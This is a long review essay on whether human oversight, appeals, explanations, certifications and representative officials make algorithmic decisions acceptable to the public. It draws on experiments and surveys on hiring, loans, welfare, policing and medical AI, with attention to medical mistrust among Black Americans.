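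The benefit of contestability partly reflects the choice of questions, because one of the seven asked about correctability, and an appeal improved that answer far more than any other. Participants recognised that Kim could appeal, but they didn't think this gave Kim much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed well below zero.

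In an exploratory analysis, including the employee slightly lowered participants' ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was. One possible reason is that some participants, 39 of the 267, commented that using an algorithm helps keep human bias out. Yet 75 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included the employee. Those whose version did include the employee seem not to have counted that as human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not human, and that they still see an AI with a human supervisor as not human.

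### Is deciding different from supervising?

Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation for why their results differ from those of the loan study. In their experiment the human made the decision, whereas the bank employee only supervised. On this view, people want a human to make the decision and see little value in having a human watch a machine make it.

A follow-up study gives this some support. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then ran an experiment with 223 participants about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. They describe a combination of human and AI in which the human treats the AI's output as one source of information alongside their own knowledge and judgement. Participants rated this combination as more able and more benevolent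 than the AI alone, and those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also tended to find the process fairer. The researchers note that two earlier experiments in which a human supervised the AI, including their own loan study, had found no benefit. In the other experiment, the human supervised every decision, so the loan study's result can't be explained entirely by its employee looking only at doubtful cases.

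Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found the opposite when a human only oversees the AI. They asked Americans on a crowdsourcing site to rate the legitimacy of government decisions, from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to parole. Each respondent rated 30 short descriptions on a slider from −100 to 100. One group rated decisions by a computer program, and another rated decisions by people.

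| Arrangement | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| AI decides, and the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision | 8.9 |
| AI decides, and the organisation notifies citizens of this | −3.9 |
| Humans decide without AI | −8.7 |
| AI decides, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.4 |

Respondents saw the AI's decisions as more legitimate when a professional was hired to oversee them, even though nothing in the description gave that professional the final say. They also saw these decisions as more legitimate than decisions made by humans alone. With the other features held constant, legitimacy was 11 points higher with an overseer than with a notice, about the same as the gain from reducing mistakes by ten percentage points. The difference was largest for parole (19 points), policing (17) and healthcare (13). For potholes it was only 2 points and not statistically significant.

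The comparison with "neither notice nor oversight" exaggerates the benefit of human oversight, because respondents in that condition read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight over the decision", which is likely to lower their ratings. But respondents also rated oversight above notice, so that wording can't explain the whole benefit. This suggests that people give some credit to a human who merely supervises.

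Whether participants could compare the options may matter at least as much as the human's role. Wang and colleagues' job seekers compared two systems side by side, and Waldman and Martin's respondents rated 30 descriptions in a row, so both groups could notice when a human was missing. Each participant in the loan study saw only one version, which Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge may have weakened the employee's effect. Their later review describes a study of complex tasks in which people preferred a human assisted by AI to a human alone only when they saw both arrangements.

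Like a participant in the loan study, a patient who receives a letter from her hospital reads about only one arrangement and doesn't see the alternative without a doctor. If people value the human because they see that comparison, the hiring experiment overstates how much the hospital would gain by mentioning its doctor. To settle this, researchers would need to include both a deciding human and a supervising human in the same experiment and show some participants only one of them, which none of these studies did.

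### Which kind of review people want

If the option to appeal makes a decision acceptable more reliably than human supervision does, the form of the appeal matters. In 2022 Lyons and three co-researchers compared several ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants in that study thought an appeal was fairest if it let them submit new information, because they felt that this gave them a voice. When participants had to choose between desirable features, they ranked the type and speed of the review above who did the reviewing.

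In this ranking, how the review is set up seems to matter more than who does it, but the choice of reviewer did not include, for example, someone from one's own community or someone independent of the bank. The loan study did not reproduce the preference for new information either. Its participants found both kinds of appeal about equally fair overall, though they considered it more ethical for a new human to decide.

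People generally prefer human reviewers to algorithmic ones. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people want control over the process to improve their chances, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. The proposed explanation is close to Thibaut and Walker's original account of why people value a hearing. It is harder to reconcile with the hiring experiment, where the value of an appeal did not depend on how many mistakes there were to correct. But people may hope to persuade a reviewer even when the rejection was correct, so their wish for influence need not rise with the error rate.

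*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, found that people saw algorithmic decisions as less flexible and less compassionate than they wanted. In the loan study, 47 of the 267 participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss the result with a human. Some thought a human would relent in a borderline case, or at least treat Kim with compassion.

A reviewer who can be lenient with one applicant can also be harder on another. The patient whose mother was ignored for months has little reason to expect a doctor to use that discretion in her favor. If, as Lyons and colleagues suggest, people prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them, that preference should be weaker among those who have tried to influence such people before and failed. This would limit the appeal of human review, though their explanation doesn't show for how many people.

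In the hiring experiment, applicants valued an appeal slightly more when a human was already in charge than when the AI decided alone (a difference of 0.025, which held up in only one of two statistical models). If they wanted an appeal mainly so that a human would look at their case, they should have valued it more when the AI decided alone. Perhaps people expect more from an appeal when the organisation already gives humans some authority.

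### Notices, audits and reasons

Organisations often rely on measures that are cheaper than a human decision-maker or an appeal, such as telling people that they use AI, publishing an impact statement or paying for an audit. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who ran the study of government decisions, also ran nine surveys on decisions by firms, which they report in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). Notices and impact statements generally did not make a firm's decisions seem more legitimate. An appeal did help when the outcome was bad. But when the firm based its decision on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or a person's race, neither an appeal nor a good outcome could make up for it.

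The last finding shows a limit to what structure can achieve. If people believe that a hospital's system treats patients differently by race, an appeal procedure may do little to persuade them that its decisions are legitimate. They would first want the hospital to end the difference in treatment, or to show convincingly that there is none.

Bias audits were the least valued feature in the hiring experiment, perhaps because they give rejected applicants no right they can use. New York City's audit law also requires employers to explain how applicants can request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one. The average value of 0.068 for audits may hide differences between applicants, however, because an audit matters most to people in groups that the tool might reject unfairly.

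Giving reasons worked much better. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters from three fictional cases. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student was applying for a master's programme. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

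The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, and some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. Others set out the general criteria, with or without explaining how they applied to the case. The mother might read that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places (a causal reason), or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away (a counterfactual reason). The table, calculated from the researchers' statistical model, shows how fair participants found each decision on a seven-point scale, compared with a signed letter that gave no reasons.

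| Reasons in the letter | Signed by a human | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Criteria and counterfactual reason | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Criteria and causal reason | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Participants preferred the human in every row of the table, but they rated an automated letter that explained the individual case as fairer than a human-signed letter that didn't. If a welfare office can provide only a signature or a proper explanation, the explanation looks like the better choice. Individual explanations also cut the fairness gap between human and automated decisions by more than half. The gap practically disappeared in the university case and was no longer statistically significant in the asylum case, but it remained noticeable in the daycare case.

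The result in the second row is less reassuring. A sentence about "applicable regulations" gave the mother no information she hadn't already assumed, but it still raised ratings by 0.3 or 0.4 points. The human in this experiment appeared only as a signature, and participants did not know whether the official had thought about the case or just signed the letter. An authority could use either the sentence or the signature to make its decisions look fairer without changing them.

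### Whose acceptance did the experiments measure?

None of the four studies with the most detailed results broke them down by race, income or disability, so they cannot show whether a human, an appeal or an explanation works for people who distrust the institution that provides it.

| Study | Whose case participants judged | What the researchers reported about groups | By race, income or disability? |
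|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Their own, hypothetically | Effect of a human by gender, age and previous evaluation by AI | No |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loan study | Kim's | Age and education of the sample, and some results by knowledge of AI | No |
| Waldman and Martin | Nobody's in particular | Age and gender of the sample | No |
| Henning and Langenbach | A fictional asylum seeker's, mother's and student's | Ratings by age, gender, parenthood and experience | No |

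The main findings of the other studies also cover their participants as a whole, except that Lyons and colleagues distinguished people by their desire for control. Researchers who compared groups found some modest differences. In the hiring experiment, a human in charge was worth 0.289 to women and 0.253 to men. In Germany, women rated the decisions in all three cases as less fair than men did. Neither result is much evidence about people with a history of bad treatment by officials.

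Most participants also had nothing at stake. Members of the German public judged a letter to an asylum seeker, and people on a crowdsourcing site judged parole decisions. Yurrita and colleagues told Kim's story in the third person and left out Kim's gender and age, so that participants would judge the process without being swayed by a bad result for themselves. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes much of what a rejected applicant would react to. The researchers also recruited only native English speakers from wealthier countries.

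Participants in the hiring experiment most closely resemble the people whose acceptance is in question, because they were looking for work and imagined being judged themselves. About 77% of them chose systems with a human more often than systems without one. The remaining 23% did not necessarily prefer a machine, because each person made only eight choices and the systems' other features also varied. Wang and colleagues simulated how much participants would have differed if they all had the same preference, and the real differences were only slightly larger (a standard deviation of 0.30 rather than 0.27). Participants therefore probably disagreed somewhat about the value of having a human involved, but we can't tell from the analysis who disagreed.

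Wang and colleagues could have broken down their results by race. About 16.5% of the sample was Black, or roughly 317 people who made over 2,500 choices. Judging by the precision of the overall result, that would have been enough to estimate how much Black job seekers value having a human in charge to within about 0.03 either way. The study's data are available, and if they include race, other researchers could still run the analysis. If Huo and colleagues' workplace findings carry over to hiring, job seekers who feel that employers are not on their side should care more than others about the error rate and less about whether a human is in charge.

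## What if people distrust the humans who do the checking?

When a hospital promises that a doctor will check an AI's work, it assumes that patients trust doctors more than they trust AI. Most of them probably do. But a patient who expects doctors to treat her badly, perhaps because they ignored her mother, might prefer the AI. She might distrust both, because the hospital that employs the doctor also bought the AI. Or she might still want the doctor, but less than other patients do. Some welfare claimants distrust caseworkers in much the same way, but medicine has a standard questionnaire for this kind of distrust, so researchers can compare people who have more of it with people who have less.

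### How researchers measure medical mistrust

The questionnaire is the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale, which Hayley Thompson and colleagues published in 2004. They developed it for research on breast cancer screening among Black and Latina women. Respondents rate 12 statements, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). As *Measuring research mistrust in adolescents and adults* explains, the statements form three subscales:

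| Subscale | Example | Answer that counts as mistrust |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | "People of my ethnic group should be suspicious of modern medicine" | Agree |
| Disparities in care | "In most hospitals, people of different ethnic groups receive the same kind of care" | Disagree |
| Lack of support | "Doctors have the best interests of people of my ethnic group in mind" | Disagree |

Only one of the 12 statements is about the respondent's own treatment. The others are about her ethnic group or hospitals in general, so she can score high because of what happened to her relatives.

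For *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 833 patients in Texas and Florida newly diagnosed with liver cancer. The table shows how many agreed with four of the statements and how many had an average score above 3, which the researchers counted as high mistrust.

| | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| My group should be suspicious of modern medicine | 3.5% | 10.5% | 21.1% |
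| Doctors don't take my group's complaints seriously | 5.9% | 10.0% | 20.9% |
| Doctors sometimes hide information from my group | 5.5% | 13.9% | 22.6% |
| Doctors have treated me badly because of my ethnicity | 3.5% | 4.8% | 12.2% |
| High mistrust overall | 0.7% | 3.3% | 14.2% |

High mistrust was far more common among Black patients than white patients, but only about one in seven Black patients had it. The survey probably missed some of the most mistrustful people, because it covered only patients who had come to a hospital, and a third of those eligible did not complete it.

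Other settings produce very different figures. In *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing*, a British survey of about 110 people, 76% agreed that health professionals do not take their group's complaints seriously. Race is therefore a poor proxy for mistrust. Other characteristics matter too. In *Correlates of Patient Trust in Doctors*, a study of 8,500 older Americans, Black participants trusted doctors somewhat less than white participants, but the gap between women and men was more than three times as large.

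### Tuskegee and present-day treatment

Explanations of medical mistrust among Black Americans often begin with the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932, US government researchers recruited 399 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, told them they had "bad blood", and watched the disease progress. Penicillin became widely available as a treatment in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it. By the time the press exposed the study in 1972, 128 of the men had died of syphilis or its complications, according to KFF Health News' *Stop Blaming Tuskegee, Critics Say*.

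In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2016, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Alsan and Wanamaker estimated how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study affected older Black men. They compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the disclosure, in places nearer to and further from the study's victims. Comparing by distance helped them separate the effect of the disclosure from changes that affected Black men nationwide. After the disclosure, older Black men who lived closer became more mistrustful of doctors, saw them less often and died earlier, relative to the other groups. Their estimates imply that Black men's life expectancy at 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

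Aaron Carroll raised several doubts about this in The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016). The effect appeared among Black men but not Black women, who presumably heard the same news. The area around Tuskegee also includes most of the Deep South, where Black men's care could have fallen behind for other reasons. And men may have seen doctors less because doctors turned them away. Alsan and Wanamaker replied that they were not putting all the blame on a single event. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a later reanalysis, goes further than Carroll and concludes that there is no credible evidence that the study raised Black men's mortality, so the 1.5-year figure is in serious dispute. Neither Carroll nor the reanalysis rules out that the study made Black Americans more mistrustful.

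Other critics object to how often people bring up Tuskegee. Karen Lincoln, a professor of social work, told KFF Health News during the pandemic that the Black seniors she works with in Los Angeles rarely mention it. They complain about doctors who talk down to them and nurses who answer a white roommate's call button more often than theirs. As she put it, "It's what happened to me yesterday." She called Tuskegee a scapegoat that lets officials avoid dealing with racism today. The epidemiologist Ralph Katz and his team spent 14 years looking for evidence that Tuskegee keeps Black people out of medical research, mainly by surveying thousands of people in seven cities. Black respondents were twice as wary of taking part as white respondents but just as willing when asked, whether or not they knew about Tuskegee.

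Lincoln's view doesn't fit all of the evidence. Past abuses in research came up in 12 of the 14 studies reviewed in *Determinants of Vaccine Hesitancy among African American and Black Individuals*. Some focus group participants and interviewees brought up Tuskegee themselves. But the historian Susan Reverby told The New York Times that people often use the word as a metaphor for structural racism, so someone who mentions Tuskegee may not be talking mainly about the past. In *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness*, the 72 patients who completed the mistrust scale agreed more, on average, that doctors don't take their group's complaints seriously (3.4 out of 5) than that doctors treat their group like "guinea pigs" (3.0).

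When a hospital relies on doctors to check its AI, it matters why patients distrust doctors. If the mistrust came mainly from events before 1972, patients might be willing to believe that today's doctors are different. But if it comes from how doctors treated them or their relatives last year, the hospital is asking them to rely on people they distrust to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Do people who distrust doctors prefer AI?

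Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether medical mistrust changes how people compare doctors with AI. They recruited roughly equal numbers of Black and white Americans online and gave them the mistrust scale, with seven answer options instead of five. A week later, the participants imagined sending photographs of their skin to a cancer screening service. Some read that a dermatologist would examine the photographs, and others read that an AI would. The descriptions were otherwise almost identical. Participants then rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it, both on seven-point scales.

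After exclusions, 187 participants remained. Lee and Rich split them at the median mistrust score.

| | Fairness: physician | Fairness: AI | Trust: physician | Trust: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mistrust (99 people) | 5.99 | 5.18 | 5.78 | 4.98 |
| High mistrust (88 people) | 5.17 | 4.81 | 5.01 | 4.66 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Participants with low mistrust rated the physician as clearly fairer than the AI, by 0.81 points. Among those with high mistrust, the gap was only 0.36 points and not statistically significant. The high-mistrust group rated both as less fair than the low-mistrust group did, but the difference was more than twice as large for the physician, which narrowed the gap. They rated the physician about as fair (5.17) as the low-mistrust group rated the AI (5.18).

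Even in the mistrustful group, the physician's average was slightly higher than the AI's on both measures, so mistrust of doctors did not make people prefer the AI. The patient with the scan may well distrust the doctor and still not want the AI to decide alone.

Lee and Rich conclude that people with high mistrust find the AI and the physician equally fair and trustworthy, but their data can't show this. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the mistrustful group's fairness gap of −0.16 (in the AI's favour) to 0.88 (in the physician's). That range includes both zero and 0.81, the gap among trusting participants. To show that the ratings were equal, Lee and Rich would have needed an equivalence test, like the one in the hiring experiment, and probably many more participants.

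They also tested each group separately and did not report whether the two gaps differed from each other. The gaps differ by 0.45 points, and by the same rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The study therefore only suggests that mistrust narrows the gap between doctors and AI.

The median split makes this harder to judge because it always puts about half the sample in the high-mistrust group, however trusting the participants are. That group's average score was about 4.3 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so many of its members were lukewarm about doctors rather than deeply suspicious. The split also groups people just above the median with people at the top of the scale. In the high-mistrust group, Black participants had higher mistrust scores than white participants (4.47 against 3.94) and rated the decisions as less fair (4.82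 against 5.40). Using each person's actual score would have lost less information and might have revealed a stronger effect.

The dermatologist in this experiment worked without AI. Lee and Rich did not test a doctor who checks an AI's result, though they doubt that adding one would reassure people with high mistrust.

### What mistrustful patients wanted to know

Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, 15 of them Black and most with fairly high mistrust, and asked what they would want to know about an AI that screens for skin cancer.

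| What they wanted to know | Number of people |
|---|---|
| How accurate the AI is | 13 |
| How it analyses pictures and learned to do so | 5 |
| How long it has been in use | 4 |
| Whether an official body has certified it | 4 |
| Who can see their data, and other privacy questions | 3 |
| Whether a human doctor takes part or double-checks the result | 2 |

Only two people asked whether a doctor would be involved, which is the safeguard hospitals advertise most. Some of the others may have assumed that one would be, and Lee and Rich warn against generalising from such small numbers.

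Six Black participants with medium or high mistrust worried that the AI might be biased. They wanted to know how accurate it was on darker skin, because an AI can do well on average and still miss cancers in people like them. Another six participants, three of them Black, thought that an AI could not be unfair. Some of them pointed out that doctors are biased against Black patients and hoped that AI would avoid the problem. The similar average ratings in the experiment could therefore hide a split between people who would rather have the AI and people who expect it to be as biased as their doctors.

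The interviewees then read four descriptions of the same AI. All of them were somewhat reassured by the version that gave numbers, such as the 129,450 images the AI had learned from and its performance against 21 dermatologists. Adding a promise to be "fair to all patients" had mixed results, and one Black woman said it made her worry about something she hadn't considered before. Fifteen of the 21 interviewees liked a specific promise to prevent racial and gender bias best. But the man with the highest mistrust score said it would be "lip service" unless the developers did more, such as running clinical trials in areas where people of color live.

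Most of these requests are for evidence about results. Similarly, the "separatists" in Huo and colleagues' workplace survey cared mainly about outcomes. But some interviewees also cared who the doctor was. One Black woman with high mistrust said that doctors had mostly treated her fairly, and she thought this was because she had seen mainly Black or other minority doctors. Experiments that vary a doctor's race can test this explanation.

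### Trust in health systems that use AI

A patient usually can't choose which AI her hospital buys or who checks it, so she also has to trust the hospital. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 US adults in the summer of 2023. About 66% had low trust that their health system would use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them.

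People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 0.57 times the odds of trusting their health system to protect them from harm by AI, and 0.66 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. If 45 out of 100 people without this experience trusted the system to protect them, about 32 out of 100 otherwise similar people with it would. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference to trust, so a leaflet that explains the technology may not help much.

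General trust in the health system mattered most. People with high general trust had about four times the odds of trusting the system with AI. Nong and Platt held general trust constant when they estimated the effect of discrimination. But discrimination probably lowers general trust too, so its full effect is probably larger than they estimated.

With everything else held constant, Black respondents were no less likely than white respondents to trust their health system to use AI responsibly, and slightly more likely to trust it to protect them from harm (an odds ratio of 1.37). The model compares Black and white people who have the same general trust and the same experience of discrimination, which removes two of the main ways race could matter. The results therefore don't show that Black Americans as a whole trust hospitals more, but they do suggest that people's experiences in hospitals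 predict their trust better than their race does.

### A doctor who reviews the AI's plan

A newer survey comes closer to the situation of the patient with the scan. In *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention*, Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026) asked 1,939 US adults to imagine that a blood test had shown they were at risk of type 2 diabetes. In one scenario, an AI tool drew up a treatment plan from their medical records, and their doctor reviewed and updated it before discussing it with them. In the other, their doctor told them about a chatbot that gave diet and exercise advice and could suggest that they contact their doctor. Everyone read both scenarios, in random order.

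Overall, about 47% were comfortable with the doctor using AI, and 39% with the chatbot. But Black respondents had about half the odds of white respondents of being comfortable with the doctor using AI (odds ratio 0.51). The researchers had adjusted for factors such as education, trust in the health system's use of AI and how respected people felt when seeking care. If half of white respondents were comfortable, about a third of comparable Black respondents would be. The two groups did not differ significantly in their comfort with the chatbot.

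A rough calculation from the overall figures and the unadjusted odds ratios suggests that just over half of white respondents were comfortable when the doctor reviewed the plan, but fewer than two-fifths were comfortable with the chatbot. Among Black respondents, about two-fifths were comfortable with either. The doctor's review seems to have reassured white respondents but made almost no difference to Black respondents. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues likewise say that everyone except Black adults was more comfortable with physicians' use of AI.

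This survey found the pattern that Lee and Rich's experiment hinted at, but in a larger, nationally representative sample and with a doctor who was actually overseeing an AI. Here too, Black respondents did not clearly prefer the AI without the doctor, but they gave the doctor's involvement less credit.

The survey doesn't show why this gap exists. It did not include the mistrust scale or questions about past discrimination, and adjusting for feeling respected did not remove the gap. Also, only the doctor's plan included medication, so the scenarios differed in more than the doctor's role. Some respondents may have objected to the medication, or to a doctor having more power over their treatment, rather than to the doctor as a check on the AI.

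Hispanic respondents were also less comfortable than white respondents with the doctor using AI, but that difference was no longer significant after the adjustment.

### Clinicians, certificates and training data

If a doctor's check reassures some patients less than others, a hospital could add safeguards that don't depend on the doctor. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, compared several such safeguards in a conjoint experiment with 3,000 US adults. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph, and chose one visit from each of six pairs. The table shows how much each feature of a visit changed the probability that respondents chose that visit.

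| Feature of the visit | Change in probability of choice |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 0.191 |
| Clinician present | 0.184 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population, instead of no information | 0.119 |
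| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator | 0.111 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | 0.111 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 0.078 |
| AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people, instead of no information | No significant change |

Respondents cared most about how well the AI performed. A clinician's presence mattered more than any single certificate, but only about as much as the AI performing as well as a general practitioner rather than worse. Results for trust in the diagnosis were very similar. As in the hiring experiment, having a human involved and a large improvement in accuracy both mattered a lot. The table showed respondents that a clinician would be present but not what the clinician would do, so some may have wanted an expert to check the diagnosis and others someone to talk to.

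The local hospital's certificate carried the least weight, although local testing may be the most useful kind. Bracic and colleagues point out that an AI that passes a national review can still perform worse in a particular hospital, and only a local check can show whether it works there. The patient with the scan would have her own reason to discount that certificate, which would come from the hospital that ignored her mother. She might trust FDA approval or Mayo Clinic certification more, since neither depends on her hospital's judgment. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not measure medical mistrust.

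The article also doesn't report its main results by race, although 382 of the respondents were Black and 504 Hispanic. The researchers did compare women and men, who valued the safeguards about equally, though women trusted visits with AI less overall. The average results held up when the researchers controlled for respondents' characteristics, but that doesn't show whether different groups wanted different things. The average effect of a clinician was 0.184, which is also what the study would have found if the effect were zero among Black respondents and 0.21 among everyone else. With 382 Black respondents, the researchers could have estimated the effect for that group to within about 0.03.

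The average result for training data may obscure a similar split. On average, respondents reacted to an AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men as they did to one they knew nothing about. Perhaps they assumed the worst when they had no information. Or white men might have been indifferent to such an AI, or even expected it to work well for them, while Black women avoided it. This difference matters medically in the rash scenario because diagnostic accuracy can vary with skin tone. The six worried interviewees in Lee and Rich's study had asked about this.

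## Does it help when the overseer shares the person's background?

Without changing its rules, a hospital could try to win over a patient who distrusts its doctors by having a doctor from her own community check the AI's reading of her scan. Public administration scholars have studied this idea for decades as representative bureaucracy, the theory that a public workforce serves people better when it resembles them.

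Chang's *Recurring Street-Level Encounters* (2025) separates three ideas in the theory that are easy to confuse. Passive representation means only that the workforce has the same make-up as the public. Active representation means that officials use their discretion to help people like themselves, as when a Black officer lets a Black driver off with a warning. Symbolic representation means that people's trust rises just from seeing officials like themselves, without any action by those officials.

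If symbolic representation works, the hospital could gain some of the patient's trust straight away by putting the new doctor's name and photograph in its letter. That would be easy but a little worrying, because the check itself would be no better than before. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) reviews research in which Black citizens thought more highly of a police department with more Black officers, even when it drew more complaints of misconduct and performed worse. It also describes a study of police searches in which Black and white citizens were each less likely to regard the actions of officers of the other race as legitimate. An institution that changes its staff to win one group's trust may therefore lose some of another group's trust.

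### A police officer or a camera

*Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) tested whether people are more likely to favour machines when officials don't share their race. In the study, 116 Black and 278 white Americans read an invented news story about a dangerous intersection, where the city would either station police or install a camera to catch drivers who ran the red light. A picture showed two officers, both Black in one version and both white in the other. Respondents then rated how fair each option was and how much they favoured it.

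Université Laval's French-language summary, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, reports that 59% of Black respondents preferred the camera when the officers in the picture were white, compared with 43% when the officers were Black. The gap was wider on a measure that included fairness (69% against 45%). The picture made no significant difference to white respondents.

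The first of these results is less certain than it looks. If about half of the 116 Black respondents saw each picture, a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap between −2 and 34 points, so the gap would be significant only under a fairly lenient test. The 24-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers' conference abstract for an earlier version of the experiment, *Humans or Machines*, had also predicted that the officers' race would matter most to African American respondents.

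Black respondents who saw white officers also worried more about being searched. About 36% of them ranked the likelihood of a search among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. A camera cannot search a car, so some respondents may have favoured it to avoid meeting the police, rather than because they expected it to judge their driving more fairly. A red-light camera is also much simpler than a machine that reads scans or scores welfare claims, because it applies one fixed rule.

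The camera these respondents preferred might not treat them equally either. *Study: Chicago Speed Cameras More Equitable Than Police* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Black and white drivers' shares of camera tickets in Chicago closely matched their shares of the traffic, which was not true of police stops. But ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* found that the burden of the city's camera fines fell unevenly. Both can be right, because a camera that treats every car alike will still fine one group more often if more of that group drives past it. ProPublica adds that Rochester and Miami ended their camera programmes partly because of the burden on low-income residents.

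### Who should review a welfare application?

Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey ran their own experiment on a more routine decision. They asked 970 Americans to imagine that a reviewer would check their welfare applications for eligibility and completeness. Each participant made three choices, each between two reviewers. The reviewers were government officials or algorithms with less than one year to six years of training, and the officials also varied by race and gender. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that participants chose a reviewer.

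| Change to the reviewer | All (970) | Black participants (225) | White participants (591) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official instead of algorithm | 0.103 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| White official instead of Black official | −0.035 (not significant) | −0.109 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Hispanic official instead of Black official | −0.057 | −0.150 | −0.038 (not significant) |
| 1–4 years of training instead of less than one | 0.159 | 0.123 | 0.163 |
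| 5–6 years of training instead of less than one | 0.298 | 0.116 | 0.345 |

In the sample as a whole, training mattered about five times as much as the largest difference by race. Among Black participants, though, the official's race mattered about as much as five or six years of training. The average hides this difference, as it may have done in the hiring and rash experiments. An agency that relied only on the average would probably spend its money on training and neglect recruitment.

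White participants gave training about three times as much weight as Black participants did, a gap too large to blame on chance. Gaozhao and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps an official's years of working in the welfare system reassure people less when they expect that system to treat them badly. Some participants on the crowdsourcing site may also have clicked through without reading much. That would shrink every effect in their group, but then the preference for Black officials should have shrunk too.

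The evidence is thin for the study's most quoted conclusion, that Black participants had no clear preference between the algorithm and an official who was not Black. Only 56 Black participants chose between a Black official and an algorithm, making 62 choices in total, and they were 0.301 more likely to choose the official. In the 103 choices that 84 Black participants made between an algorithm and a white or Hispanic official, the official's advantage was 0.105. That was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.31, so it includes a preference as strong as the one for the Black official. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between the two results about one time in four.

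The result therefore resembles Lee and Rich's finding about dermatologists. Distrust or a lack of representation may narrow the gap between humans and machines, but neither study shows that it closes the gap or that people prefer the machine. Miller and Keiser did find that a majority preferred the machine, but they studied policing, where the alternative was an armed officer at the roadside, who is much more threatening than a welfare reviewer checking whether someone has filled in every box.

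Participants also gave officials 38% higher odds than algorithms of being able to "apply equity", but they didn't expect officials to apply the rules less consistently. Some may have wanted a reviewer who could make allowances for people's circumstances.

In both experiments, the human and the machine are alternatives for the same job. Most laws on AI oversight instead require an official to check an algorithm's decisions, and neither study measured how people feel about a Black or white official in that role.

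### When money is at stake

Survey respondents lose nothing by preferring one face to another, but *Does Black and Blue Matter?* (Alston and Owens, 2023) tested whether the race of the police changes what people do when their choices affect how much they are paid. Black and white participants imagined driving through a real but unnamed American city with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They earned more by driving faster but paid a fine if they got a ticket, and the chance of a ticket was based on real records from that city's police. Each participant learned whether the city and its police force were mostly white or mostly non-white.

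Black participants chose to drive at about 46 miles per hour whether or not the police force resembled the city's population. White participants drove faster, at 49 on average, and faster still when the force was not representative. A representative force reduced speeding overall, but only because it slowed the white drivers, who had the most trust in the police to begin with.

Black participants did care about officers' race. They were willing to pay 167% more than white participants to learn the racial make-up of the police in another city, and twice as many of them (12%) reported thinking about officers' race when they chose a speed. In a follow-up survey, Black respondents expected Black officers to treat Black drivers better than white officers would. Symbolic representation predicts this expectation, but it didn't show in how Black participants drove.

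Alston and Owens suggest that people may want the information so they can feel comfortable with their choice, even if it doesn't change that choice. Speed may also be a poor measure of trust, because distrust could have two effects that cancel out. A driver who expects biased police to ticket her more often has a reason to slow down, but she has less reason to if she thinks they will ticket her whatever she does.

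### A photograph and a conversation

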